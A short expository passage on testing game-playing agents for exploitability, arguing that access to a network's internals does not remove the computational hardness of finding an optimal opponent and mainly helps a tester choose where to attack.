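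Internal access also doesn't remove the computational problem. A network's weights determine its exploitability, just as the rules of chess determine the result of perfect play, but in both cases the calculation may be infeasible. Freund and colleagues prove that, for agents with a finite number of states and random changes of state, finding an approximately optimal opponent is PSPACE-complete, even with a complete description of the agent. Computer scientists know of no efficient method that solves every case of such a problem, and doubt that one exists.

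In a small game, the agent's behaviour is therefore enough to support a claim about its worst-case payoff. In a large game, access to the agent's internals is most useful for suggesting where to attack, and the tester can confirm any weakness it reveals by playing against the agent. If searching the internals reveals nothing, the tester again has a failed attack, unless she can turn what she knows about the network into a proof that covers every opponent.
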